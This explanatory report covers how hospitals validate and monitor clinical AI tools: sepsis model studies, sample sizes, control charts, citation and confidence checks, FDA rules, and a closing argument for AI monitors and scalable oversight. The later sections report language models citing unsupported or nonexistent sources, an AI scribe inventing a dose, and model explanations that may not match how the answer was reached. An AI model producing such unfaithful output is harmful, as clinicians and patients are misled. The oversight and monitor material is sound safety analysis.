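Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that it began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan paper appeared. It released version 2 in 2022. The new model uses an international consensus definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and signs of failing organs. Hospitals can also retrain it on data from their own past patients.

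Four health systems tested version 2 after switching to it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 patient encounters in Michigan, Oregon, Georgia and Ohio. All four systems had retrained the model locally. To compare them, the researchers found the score at which each system's model would catch 60% of its sepsis cases.

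| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Georgia) | MetroHealth (Ohio) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

Version 2 beat version 1 at every site and on every measure, and most of its advantage remained when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first suspected sepsis. Epic's own figures for version 2, 0.83 to 0.86, were fair. But its performance still varied a good deal, and a hospital can't safely borrow another's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught well under 60% of its cases. Emory would have had many more false alarms if it had used Michigan's threshold of 14.

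The table also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour before a blood count had come back, because the model isn't reliable then. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, a threshold of 14 catches about 42% of Michigan's cases instead of 60%. The speed of a hospital's laboratory therefore affects how well its sepsis software works, and the AUROC doesn't show this.

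Hospitals should also check which version they have. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using version 2. It said more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### Local validation step by step

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give a good example of a local test in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They evaluated version 2 of the sepsis model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, before deciding whether to use it. Few hospitals could run a study this large, but smaller ones can follow the same steps.

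The hospital starts with a retrospective test, running the tool on past patients and comparing its output with their known outcomes. These have to be patients whose data wasn't used to train the tool, which is especially important if the hospital has retrained it. Dutta and colleagues, for example, trained a model on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from 2024. If the tool is meant to give early warning, the hospital should also discard any output that came after clinicians had begun to act.

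A retrospective test is inexpensive and puts no patient at risk, but it can make a tool look better than it is. The editorial *Translating machine learning innovations into clinical practice* points out that such a test can't establish whether the information a model needs will be available at the point of care. For example, a record may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the result arrived two hours later. The test may then give the tool a result that no one had yet seen.

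Silent running, or shadow testing, avoids this problem. The tool runs on current patients, but their clinicians don't see its output. At Mass General Brigham, the model scored every adult in hospital every 15 minutes from mid-March to the end of August 2024, and the system stored the scores without displaying them. The researchers checked 35 patients' records by hand to make sure their computer searches identified sepsis correctly, then compared the scores with what happened in 198,494 encounters.

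The same scores from the tool gave different results under three common definitions of sepsis. Sepsis-3 gave 5,832 cases and an AUROC of 0.89, Medicare's quality measure gave 2,366 cases and an AUROC of 0.94, and a definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for surveillance gave 3,881 cases and an AUROC of 0.85. A hospital therefore needs to decide what counts as a case before the test, since otherwise it could choose the definition that makes the tool look best.

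It should also break the results down by type of patient. The overall AUROC of 0.89 reflects many easy comparisons, such as scoring a person with a sprained ankle lower than someone who is critically ill. Two-thirds of the encounters were with people who went home from the emergency department, and only 374 of those 135,163 had sepsis. Among patients admitted to hospital through the emergency department, the AUROC was 0.75, which is the more relevant figure for a doctor on a ward.

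The same breakdown can reveal whether a tool works less well for some ethnic groups. Here the AUROC was 0.92 for Black patients and 0.88 for white patients. It was 0.90 for patients in the "multiracial or other" category, but that group had only 36 cases of sepsis, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.94.

The hospital then chooses a threshold, which depends mostly on who will respond to the alerts. At a score of 9, the Mass General Brigham model caught 82% of sepsis cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning, and 11% of its flags were correct. That is roughly 250 flagged patients a day across nine hospitals, about 29 of whom had sepsis. The health system might accept this if nurses can check a flagged patient in two minutes, but it probably shouldn't if every flag means a doctor's visit and a set of blood tests. The scores are little help in choosing the threshold,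 because a score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% risk.

### How many patients a test needs

A small test can give a very misleading figure. The number of true cases needed to estimate a tool's sensitivity is approximately:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

Here p is the sensitivity the hospital expects and d is the margin of error it will accept, with 95% confidence. For a sensitivity of around 85%, measured to within 5 percentage points:

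n = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 0.05² ≈ 196

All 196 patients must have the disease. If 5% of patients have it, the hospital needs about 3,900 patients in all, and if 2% have it, about 9,800. A separate estimate for women, or for patients over 80, needs another 196 cases from that group. Specificity is much easier to measure, because most patients don't have the disease. With the same 3,900 patients, the hospital could estimate a specificity of 95% with a margin of error below one percentage point.

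Someone also has to determine whether the patients the tool didn't flag had the condition. A hospital that checks only the flagged patients can calculate the PPV, but not how many cases the tool missed. Checking unflagged patients is easier in radiology departments, since a radiologist reads every scan anyway.

Small hospitals and clinics can rarely reach these numbers alone. Mass General Brigham includes two critical access hospitals, a US category of small, mostly rural hospitals. Together they had 102 sepsis cases among 11,215 encounters in five and a half months. With that many cases, a measured sensitivity of 85% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. One such hospital would need nearly two years to collect 196 cases, and by then the vendor might well have replaced the software.

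A small test can still show that a tool performs far worse than its vendor claims. Suppose a clinic has 20 confirmed cases and the vendor says the tool catches 85%. The clinic decides beforehand to reject the tool if it catches 13 or fewer. If the vendor is right, the clinic has about a 2% chance of rejecting the tool. If the tool really catches only half of the cases at this clinic, that chance is about 94%. Twenty cases are too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%, so the clinic should not quote its result as a precise estimate.

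A clinic can also run the tool silently for two weeks and count the alerts to see whether its staff could handle them. This doesn't require knowing which alerts are correct. To estimate sensitivity properly, the clinic will have to pool its cases with those of similar clinics or rely on results from a larger hospital that treats the same sort of patients.

### Watching a tool after it goes live

A tool's performance will vary from month to month even if nothing is wrong. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends that hospitals use control charts, which manufacturers have long used to monitor production lines, to distinguish ordinary variation from real change. A control chart plots a figure, such as the number of missed cases, over time and raises an alarm when it goes beyond the range that chance would normally produce.

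The brain-bleed software in the earlier example misses one bleed in 52, and five in 52 after the hospital replaces its scanner. The hospital could count misses in batches of 52 bleeds. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations above the expected number of misses, which here is just under four, so four or more misses in a batch would set off the alarm. Before the scanner changes, about 2% of batches will set it off by chance. Afterwards about 75% will, so the hospital should notice the problem within a batch or two. But if only 2% of its head scans show a bleed, each batch takes 2,600 scans.

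This simple chart is poor at detecting smaller changes. If the software begins to miss three bleeds per batch, the count may stay below four for a long time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart deals with this by carrying the excess forward:

new total = old total + misses − allowance (or zero, if the result is negative)

If the allowance is two misses per batch, a batch with three misses adds one to the total. Four such batches in a row take the total from 0 to 4, which raises the alarm if it is set to go off above three.

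Feng and colleagues simulated a tool that forecasts blood pressure and introduced a change at the 30th patient. Their CUSUM chart flagged the change at the 35th. Conditions in real hospitals are messier than in a simulation, and they acknowledge that very few studies have evaluated continuous monitoring on medical data, and that most of those used simulated data or a single private dataset.

An alarm shows that something has changed but not what. Sometimes the tool's inputs have changed. COVID-19 altered patients' breathing rates and how they arrived at emergency departments, and an algorithm that used this information to predict hospital admission became less accurate. A hospital can detect such changes by charting the inputs, without waiting for outcomes, but not every change in an input makes the tool less accurate.

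In other cases the disease becomes more or less common, which changes the PPV even if the tool performs as well as before. The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change. If a hospital adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure, a patient with the same readings and drug history as one from last year may now have a different outcome. Because the inputs look normal, the hospital can detect the problem only by comparing predictions with outcomes. The remedy may be to recalibrate the tool, which means adjusting its scores to match current risks, or to retrain it entirely. Retraining can correct more complicated faults, but it needs more data and can make the tool worse.

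Most clinical departments don't have the statisticians for this testing. Feng and colleagues want hospitals to set up AI quality units that serve all departments and bring together clinicians, statisticians and IT staff. Vendors could do the monitoring instead, using data from many hospitals, but they would be judging their own products. The researchers expect hospitals and vendors to share the work in practice, and they think an independent body should do the monitoring for regulators.

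Sample size also matters for monitoring. Dutta and colleagues recalculated their model's AUROC every week and found no drift. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week, whereas the two critical access hospitals had about four.

### When the ground truth is late, missing or altered

All these charts of errors depend on someone soon finding out what was wrong with each patient. If a tool predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days, the hospital can't fully check today's predictions for a month. Feng and colleagues suggest also charting an earlier outcome, such as survival at five days. A tool that gets worse at predicting the five-day outcome has probably got worse at predicting the 30-day one, and a false alarm leads only to an investigation. Charting an earlier outcome won't help much with a tool that estimates the risk of cancer over many years.

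Some of a tool's mistakes never show up in hospital records. The usual computerised version of Sepsis-3 identifies suspected infection from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so, as Wong and colleagues point out, it can't count a patient whose sepsis went untreated. If both the tool and the doctors miss a patient's sepsis, the records will show the tool's result as a correct negative.

A harder problem is that a useful tool changes what happens to patients. Suppose a tool warns that 100 patients are about to have a dangerous fall in blood pressure, and 60 of them would have one without treatment. Staff give fluids and drugs in time to prevent 40 of these episodes. The records then show 20 correct warnings and 80 false alarms, a PPV of 20% for a tool whose true PPV was 60%. The more episodes the tool helps staff prevent, the worse it looks. A hospital that relied on these records could switch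 off a tool that was protecting patients.

Sepsis alerts can produce the opposite error. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues thought this might have inflated their results. They were somewhat reassured because recorded sepsis was no more common after version 2 went live than before, and because version 2 had replaced an older alert rather than adding a new one.

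The statistically cleanest solution is to withhold the tool's output for a random selection of patients and evaluate it on them. Feng and colleagues recognise that this is ethically difficult, since some of those patients might have benefited from a warning. The alternative is to estimate what would have happened without the tool, which depends on strong assumptions that must stay true month after month. They conclude that there is no definitive solution. This adds to the value of silent running, which is often a hospital's last chance to measure a tool before it influences anyone's treatment.

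### How much of this hospitals do

Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without validating them internally, citing a 2025 survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs*. The ASTP survey is more encouraging, but surveys like these rely on hospitals' own accounts and can't show whether an evaluation included 40 patients or 4,000.

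*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026), a short news item, reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies described a formal mechanism for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. The item doesn't identify the review, and its headline overstates the finding. A study can omit a mechanism that exists, particularly if the researchers finished soon after launch, and 12 studies can't represent hospitals in general.

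Evidence from the National Health Service suggests something similar but is just as limited. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes a checklist that researchers applied, after the fact, to two AI deployments. When the tools went live, procurement and data handling were in fairly good order, but local validation, staff readiness and rules for monitoring or stopping the tools were less complete.

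One attempt to fill the gap is the Federated AI Monitoring Service (FAMOS), which Leeds Teaching Hospitals NHS Trust has piloted on tools from outside vendors. It collects data as the tools run and puts measurements on a dashboard within 20 seconds of each output, while radiologists regularly compare their own readings with the AI's. The trust's *Insights from the FAMOS deployment at Leeds* reports that the pilot found more automation bias among clinicians at one site, as well as recurring faults in the images themselves. An accuracy figure would not have shown either problem. But the chief executive of Newton's Tree, the company that makes FAMOS, wrote the article, and it contains no figures on how many problems the system caught, how many it missed or whether staff would have noticed them anyway.

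FAMOS also lets hospitals compare results without sending patient data off site, and CHAI plans similar sharing for its registry. This could be most valuable to small clinics that will never see 196 cases of their own. But for their results to be comparable, hospitals pooling figures on a sepsis model will first have to agree on what counts as a case and whether to include scores from after treatment began.

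## Checking a single output: sources, confidence scores and explanations

Local testing can show that a tool is right nine times out of ten, but not whether a particular answer is right. The clinician has to check that answer directly, often in a minute or two. Developers provide source links, confidence scores and explanations to help.

### What makes an output checkable

In 2023 a lawyer filed a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited six nonexistent court cases. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) retells the story as a warning to medicine, because the cases looked plausible. But the error was easy to catch, since a lawyer can search a legal database for a case name and find out within a minute whether the case exists.

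This is a good check because it takes far less work than redoing the legal research, and a false citation gives a visibly different result from a real one. But it shows only whether the case exists. The lawyer has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument.

The cost matters more than it may seem. Suppose a task takes r minutes to do unaided and c minutes to check, and the tool is right with probability p. A clinician who checks every output and redoes the wrong ones spends, on average:

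c + (1 − p) × r

This saves time only if c is less than p × r. If a task takes ten minutes and the tool is right 80% of the time, the check has to take under eight minutes. The formula holds only if the check catches every error, and few checks do.

Some checks take more work than the task itself. Du, Paluch and colleagues (2024) report in *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* that a doctor found it more work to check GPT-4's responses than to make a diagnosis without them. This is one doctor's experience with an old model, but the problem is general. To check a diagnosis properly, a doctor has to go back over the symptoms and weigh the alternatives, which is most of the work of making one.

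A predicted risk is even harder to check. Suppose a score gives a patient a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month. The doctor has nothing to look up, and whether or not the patient returns, the outcome is compatible with a 30% risk. The doctor can make a separate estimate, but if the two disagree, that doesn't show which is wrong. Only the inputs are easy to check. If the score treated a weight in pounds as kilograms, for example, the record will show it. For everything else, the doctor depends on the tests on groups of patients described earlier.

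*Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* describes how physicians in the United States and the Netherlands check these models' output. They reread it, compare it with what they know, go by gut feeling or ask the model further questions. Some look at the references. A doctor going by gut feeling will catch an absurd answer but miss a plausible wrong one, and asking again is a weak check because the same model supplies both answers.

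### Source links

A language model can generate a reference from memory, as it generates the rest of its text, but the reference may then be fictitious. Alternatively, the software can first search the web or a collection of documents and give the model the relevant passages to work from, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). RAG makes invented references much rarer, but it doesn't ensure that the model's claims match the passages.

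NIST's *Building Evaluation Probes into Agentic AI* describes automated tests that the US standards institute is developing for citations in AI-written reports. The tests put three questions to each citation:

- Faithfulness: does the source actually support the claim?
- Completeness: does the text give the source's full message? If a trial found that a drug prevented strokes but doubled serious bleeding, an answer that mentions only the strokes fails.
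- Sufficiency: is the source strong enough for the claim? A report on 12 patients can't establish that a treatment saves lives.

NIST's project isn't specifically medical, but a doctor can ask the same questions. The doctor may need to read only a single paragraph to judge faithfulness, but needs at least the whole abstract to judge completeness and some knowledge of study design to judge sufficiency. The article *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds that a source must also suit the reader's situation. For example, a sound trial in adults may be little help in caring for a four-year-old.

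SourceCheckup is the best-known test of faithfulness in medicine. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used it in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* to evaluate seven language models on 800 medical questions. The team's 2024 preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, describes the method. GPT-4 wrote each question from a medical web page, and each model answered it and listed its sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into single statements and compared each statement with every source the model had listed. A statement passed if at least one source supported it.

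Even by this generous standard, between 50% and 90% of the answers, depending on the model, were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of the statements had no support, and nearly half of the answers included at least one such statement.

The preprint, which tested older models, shows that a working link is weak evidence that a source supports a statement. When GPT-4 could search the web, 99% of its links worked, but its sources supported only 69% of its statements. Nearly 80% of its answers were fully supported when the question came from a Mayo Clinic page, but only about 30% were when it came from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. Many questions that come up in practice are probably more like the Reddit questions, with no single page that answers them.

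Because GPT-4 was marking its own work, Wu and colleagues had three doctors judge 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. But SourceCheckup doesn't test completeness or sufficiency, and an unsupported statement may still be true.

Newer models don't necessarily cite better. Jin, Fang and colleagues (*Med-V1*, 2026) compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 on 40 medical questions. They asked for references in several formats, looked up each one in PubMed, the main index of medical research, and used a small language model they had trained to judge whether the article supported the claim. With the five standard citation styles, 43% to 56% of the GPT-4o references they could trace failed to support the claim, against 45% to 53% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also made several times as many claims per answer,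 so a reader would have more to check.

When the researchers asked for only PubMed identification numbers, every number led to a real article, but 86% of GPT-5's articles and 96% of GPT-4o's didn't support the claim. PubMed has assigned so many numbers that an invented one will usually match an article. Checking that the source exists will therefore catch almost none of these bad references.

These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. The checking model saw only titles and abstracts, so it would have rejected claims supported only in the full text, and it agreed with human labels on this kind of question only about 75% of the time. The two models also seem to have cited from memory, and both are now old. People also miscite sources, though less often. When Jin and colleagues ran their checker on about 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines, it flagged about 5% as contradicted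 by the cited source. Two reviewers examined 100 of the flagged citations and confirmed 32.

Source links can still help doctors a lot. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians working in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer with source links from a system called CORA, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

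The results look less comfortable when divided by what the physicians thought of the sources:

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA's answer | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: physician adopted CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA wrong, physician right at first: physician gave up the right answer | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

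The physicians had reason to trust answers with supporting sources. When most of those who rated a question found a supporting source, CORA was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% when they didn't. But they accepted most wrong answers that came with a convincing source. The bottom row has only 48 cases. The researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random, so some physicians may have accepted the answer first and then judged its source too generously, which would also be a concern.

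A doctor who has time to open only one link should open the one cited for the claim that would change the treatment. The doctor should find the sentence that supports the claim and read the text before and after it, because exceptions often appear there. The doctor should also check which patients the source is about.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number that is supposed to show how likely an output is to be right. Like a risk score, it has to be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the answers scored at 90% are correct. To test this, a hospital collects answers whose correctness somebody has established, sorts them by score and counts. Here are invented results for 500 answers:

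| Average stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 300 | 255 | 85% |
| 75% | 120 | 78 | 65% |
| 55% | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The tool is overconfident. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, weighted by the number of answers, is:

(300 × 10 + 120 × 10 + 80 × 0) ÷ 500 = 8.4 percentage points

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. A clinician who has seen the table knows to read "95%" as 85%, which means the tool is wrong about one time in seven. The developer could also build the correction into the software.

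Clinicians can use even an overconfident score to decide which answers to check first. If a department checks only the 200 answers in the lower two rows, it can find 78 of the 123 errors with 40% of the work. It will miss the other 45 errors, which have the tool's highest score. A department that can't tolerate those errors has to check every answer, so the score doesn't reduce its work.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a score useful, either. A tool that is right 75% of the time and gives every answer a score of 75% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help anyone pick out the wrong answers.

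A language model will state its confidence if asked, but it generates that number in the same way as the rest of its text, and the number may have little to do with its accuracy. One alternative is semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answer varies when it gets the same question several times. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the answers can differ. The software groups the answers by meaning, so that "twice a day" and "every 12 hours" count as the same, and then calculates:

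H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. Suppose the software queries the model ten times for a drug's starting dose. If all ten answers agree, H is 0. If seven give 5 mg, two give 10 mg and one gives 2.5 mg, H is about 0.80. If all ten are different, H is about 2.30. These values aren't probabilities, so the developer still has to test the model on questions with known answers to find out how often it is right at each level of H.

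This method catches mistakes that vary from one attempt to the next. But a model that has learned an outdated dose may give the same wrong answer ten times, and the entropy would then be zero. Software can also compare the answers of different models, which may not all have learned the same mistake.

### Explanations

An explanation is meant to show why a tool gave a particular output. For tools that read scans, it is often a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced the output. In theory, a doctor who sees that the tool relied on something irrelevant will disregard that output.

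Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a randomised trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. As Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, they were right about 73% of the time.

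The participants also saw predictions from AI models, some reasonably accurate and some that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. According to The Hospitalist, a trade publication, 226 of the participants saw heatmaps with the predictions and 231 didn't. The accurate models raised participants' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them.

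The researchers had meant the faults to be obvious. The biased models' heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice and stop relying on the predictions, but that the explanations had "seemingly no effect" on overreliance.

The trial was an online survey with no real patients, and its participants were younger than average. It ended in January 2023, before most clinicians had used a language model, and it did not test newer kinds of explanation. Even with better software, though, a heatmap will show only where the model found its evidence, not how the model interpreted it. If the model mistakes an old scar for pneumonia, the heatmap will highlight the lung, just as it would for a correct diagnosis.

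Language models can explain their answers in words, which are easier to follow than a heatmap and sometimes expose an error. Jin and colleagues reviewed 200 cases in which their checking models had disagreed with the reference answer. In 42 of them, the model had interpreted the evidence correctly but drawn a conclusion that contradicted it or didn't follow from it, an error that an attentive reader could catch. A coherent explanation is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the text a model generates to explain its answer may not describe how it reached that answer.

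More recent systems therefore break an answer into separate facts and link each one to a source, so that readers can check it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* cites a randomised study in which clinicians trusted recommendations in this form substantially more than those with traditional explanations. Greater trust is an improvement only if clinicians place it mainly in the right answers. In the dermatology study, supporting sources made physicians more willing to accept both right and wrong answers.

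### Reviewing the basis: the FDA's condition

American law gives developers a strong reason to make their software's outputs checkable. The 2016 law exempts decision-support software from device regulation only if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from ordinary medical information, and must support a professional's decision without dictating it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

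In its January 2026 guidance, the FDA recommends ways for developers to meet this last criterion. They should state the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the data it needs. They should describe in plain language how the method works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should point out anything relevant that is missing or unexpected. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can propose other ways to satisfy the law.

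The agency doesn't think software for urgent decisions can qualify, since a clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. Its examples of regulated devices include software that detects sepsis or stroke from patient records and raises an alarm. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still doesn't explain in the new version when a decision counts as time-critical.

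Software can also fail when there is plenty of time. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance, but it fails because they don't adequately disclose which information it takes from the record, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another is software that ranks treatments for depression using a database of clinical studies. It fails because the doctor can't read the full studies or see which of them best match the patient.

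The guidance doesn't mention large language models, and whether one can meet this condition depends on what "basis" means. If it means the calculation inside the model, no clinician can review it. AHRQ explains that deep learning models make predictions from patterns spread across many layers of numerical weights, not through steps that a person could follow.

But the FDA seems to mean something less demanding. One of its acceptable examples is software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease, identifies the guidelines it uses and describes how the patient's details match their criteria. A language model restricted to a set of current guidelines could plausibly do the same and link to the passage that supports each option. The clinician would review the guideline and the match without needing to know how the model found them.

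A general-purpose model that answers any medical question would have much more difficulty. Its developer can't usefully describe a training set that includes much of the internet, or report clinical results for every question a doctor might ask. The model could list the variables that influenced its recommendation, but nobody could be sure the list was accurate.

Clinicians may not properly review even a tool that meets the condition. In *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (Hussain, 2024), physicians saw a machine learning model's predictions for invented myeloma patients, along with information about the model's quality. They rated the model as more reliable after reading this information, but most couldn't describe the validation it reported. According to a summary in The Regulatory Review, the legal scholar Nicholson Price argues that most clinicians lack the time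 or expertise for such reviews. The law requires only that the developer intend to make a review possible, so a tool can qualify for the exemption even if hardly anyone carries one out.

### A visit note with one invented dose

A woman with high blood pressure tells her doctor that she is taking her metoprolol, and the doctor tells her to keep taking it. Neither mentions the dose. The AI scribe drafts a note that includes "continue metoprolol 50 mg twice daily", but her record lists 25 mg twice daily.

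Errors are common in notes written by AI scribes. AHRQ cites an evaluation that found errors in 70% of these notes, but AHRQ doesn't say how many were serious. This error is easy to overlook because 50 mg twice daily is a normal dose.

A source link would expose the error if it led to the recording. The doctor could click on the sentence, listen to that moment, and know within seconds that nobody mentioned a dose. A link to a drug reference would do harm, because the reference would list 50 mg twice daily as a standard dose and the doctor might take that as confirmation of the note.

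A confidence score might help. The software could draft the note ten times and flag the sentence if the dose kept changing. But if 50 mg is the most common dose in the model's training data, all ten drafts may include it, and the invented dose will get a high score. An explanation would probably be the least useful aid. If asked why it wrote 50 mg, the model might reply that this is a usual dose for high blood pressure, which is true but doesn't show what this patient takes.

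The best check is to compare the note with the medication list in her record. This takes seconds, like the lawyer's database search, and gives a clear result if the list is up to date. Software can make such comparisons automatically.

The doctor can't check everything this way. If the note contains 40 statements and each takes ten seconds to verify, checking them all takes almost seven minutes, and the doctor might have done better to write the note unaided. Checking only the doses, allergies and changes to treatment might take one minute.

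Source links and confidence scores don't reveal omissions. Suppose the patient also said that she skips the evening tablet because it makes her dizzy, and the scribe left this out. The note then has no sentence about this for the doctor to click on or the software to score.

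## The argument for AI monitors, and its first premise: human review is not enough

A doctor who signs dozens of AI-drafted notes and messages a week can check a few statements in each and has to trust the rest. One proposed remedy is a monitor, which is software that would first check the outputs of the primary model (the AI system that does the clinical task) and pass the doubtful ones to a person.

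The argument for monitors has five premises:

1. Clinicians cannot reliably catch an AI tool's errors by reviewing every output.
2. A monitor can detect a useful share of those errors.
3. The monitor's mistakes are independent enough of the primary model's. If both systems tend to go wrong on the same cases, the monitor will pass the outputs it most needs to stop.
4. The monitor's alarms lead people to better decisions, at a cost in time and false alarms that a hospital can bear.
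5. People can check the monitor itself, and someone answers for it.

The argument's conclusion is that AI monitors plus selective human review are safer than clinician review alone. In selective review, people check the outputs the monitor has flagged, a sample of the others and the overall quality figures. This is called "human on the loop", and at least one mental-health system already uses it. More often, a clinician is "in the loop" and reviews each output before it takes effect.

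A hospital could reject the argument at any of the five points. If its clinicians already catch nearly all the errors, it doesn't need a monitor. A monitor won't help if it misses too many errors, fails on the same cases as the primary model, or raises more alarms than staff can handle. If nobody checks the monitor, the hospital has added a second unchecked system.

### Where the idea comes from

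AI researchers have worked on a general form of this problem, which they call scalable oversight, for about a decade. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined it as the problem of training AI models well when people can provide only limited oversight, and in 2022, Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

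Several of the proposed solutions use AI to help with supervision. In debate, AI systems argue for and against a claim, and a person judges the arguments instead of doing the underlying task. Recursive reward modelling uses a hierarchy of models, each supervising the one below it, with human judgement at the top. Process reward models score each step in a piece of reasoning. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says it is too early to rank these methods for AI agents in everyday use. The evidence for scoring individual steps comes mainly from mathematics and programming, where each step often has a verifiable answer. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, there is no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, so hospitals can't simply borrow a proven method from the AI industry.

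The medical problem is easier in one respect, because a doctor who reads a draft message attentively usually knows enough medicine to recognise bad advice. Doctors miss bad advice when they do not read attentively, and better working conditions might solve that problem. With other tools, such as a score that predicts readmission, a doctor cannot tell whether a particular output is right even with close attention, so better working conditions would not solve the problem.

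Medical proposals differ over what should trigger human review. Singha Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes that the clinical AI system itself should trigger it. The legal scholar Nicholson Price would have experts audit random samples of a tool's work after the tool is on the market, according to The Regulatory Review. Random sampling is a good way to estimate how often a tool is wrong, but it protects few patients directly. If experts check 5% of a tool's outputs, they will miss about 95% of its errors.

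### How weak human review would have to be

Whether clinicians catch errors "reliably" depends on the alternative. Suppose clinicians who review every output catch a share c of the errors. A monitor would flag a share s of the errors, and clinicians who review the flagged outputs would correct a share v of the errors among them. Selective review then catches more errors if:

s × v > c

If a monitor flags 60% of the errors and clinicians correct 80% of those, selective review catches 48% of all errors. That is an improvement if the clinicians used to catch a third of the errors, but much worse if they used to catch 80%. The formula ignores the few errors found in the sample of unflagged outputs and treats all errors as equally harmful, but it shows that the first premise could be true of one tool and false of another in the same hospital.

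### Experiments with faulty drafts, diagnoses and doses

Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors correct AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area 18 patient messages with draft replies. Four of the drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Each faulty draft was missed by at least 13 of the 20, and only one physician dealt with all four. Yet 90% said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the results.

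The medical reference service epocrates adds that the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Since they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts, they must have edited some and still left the error in. Making doctors edit a draft before sending it would therefore not be enough to prevent these errors.

The study was small and used fictional patients. It also doesn't show how many mistakes the same physicians would have made writing the replies themselves. In practice, doctors may not use most drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the records of 75 health professionals at a large New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. Low use limits the harm faulty drafts can do, but it also means staff had a lot of text to look through for little benefit.

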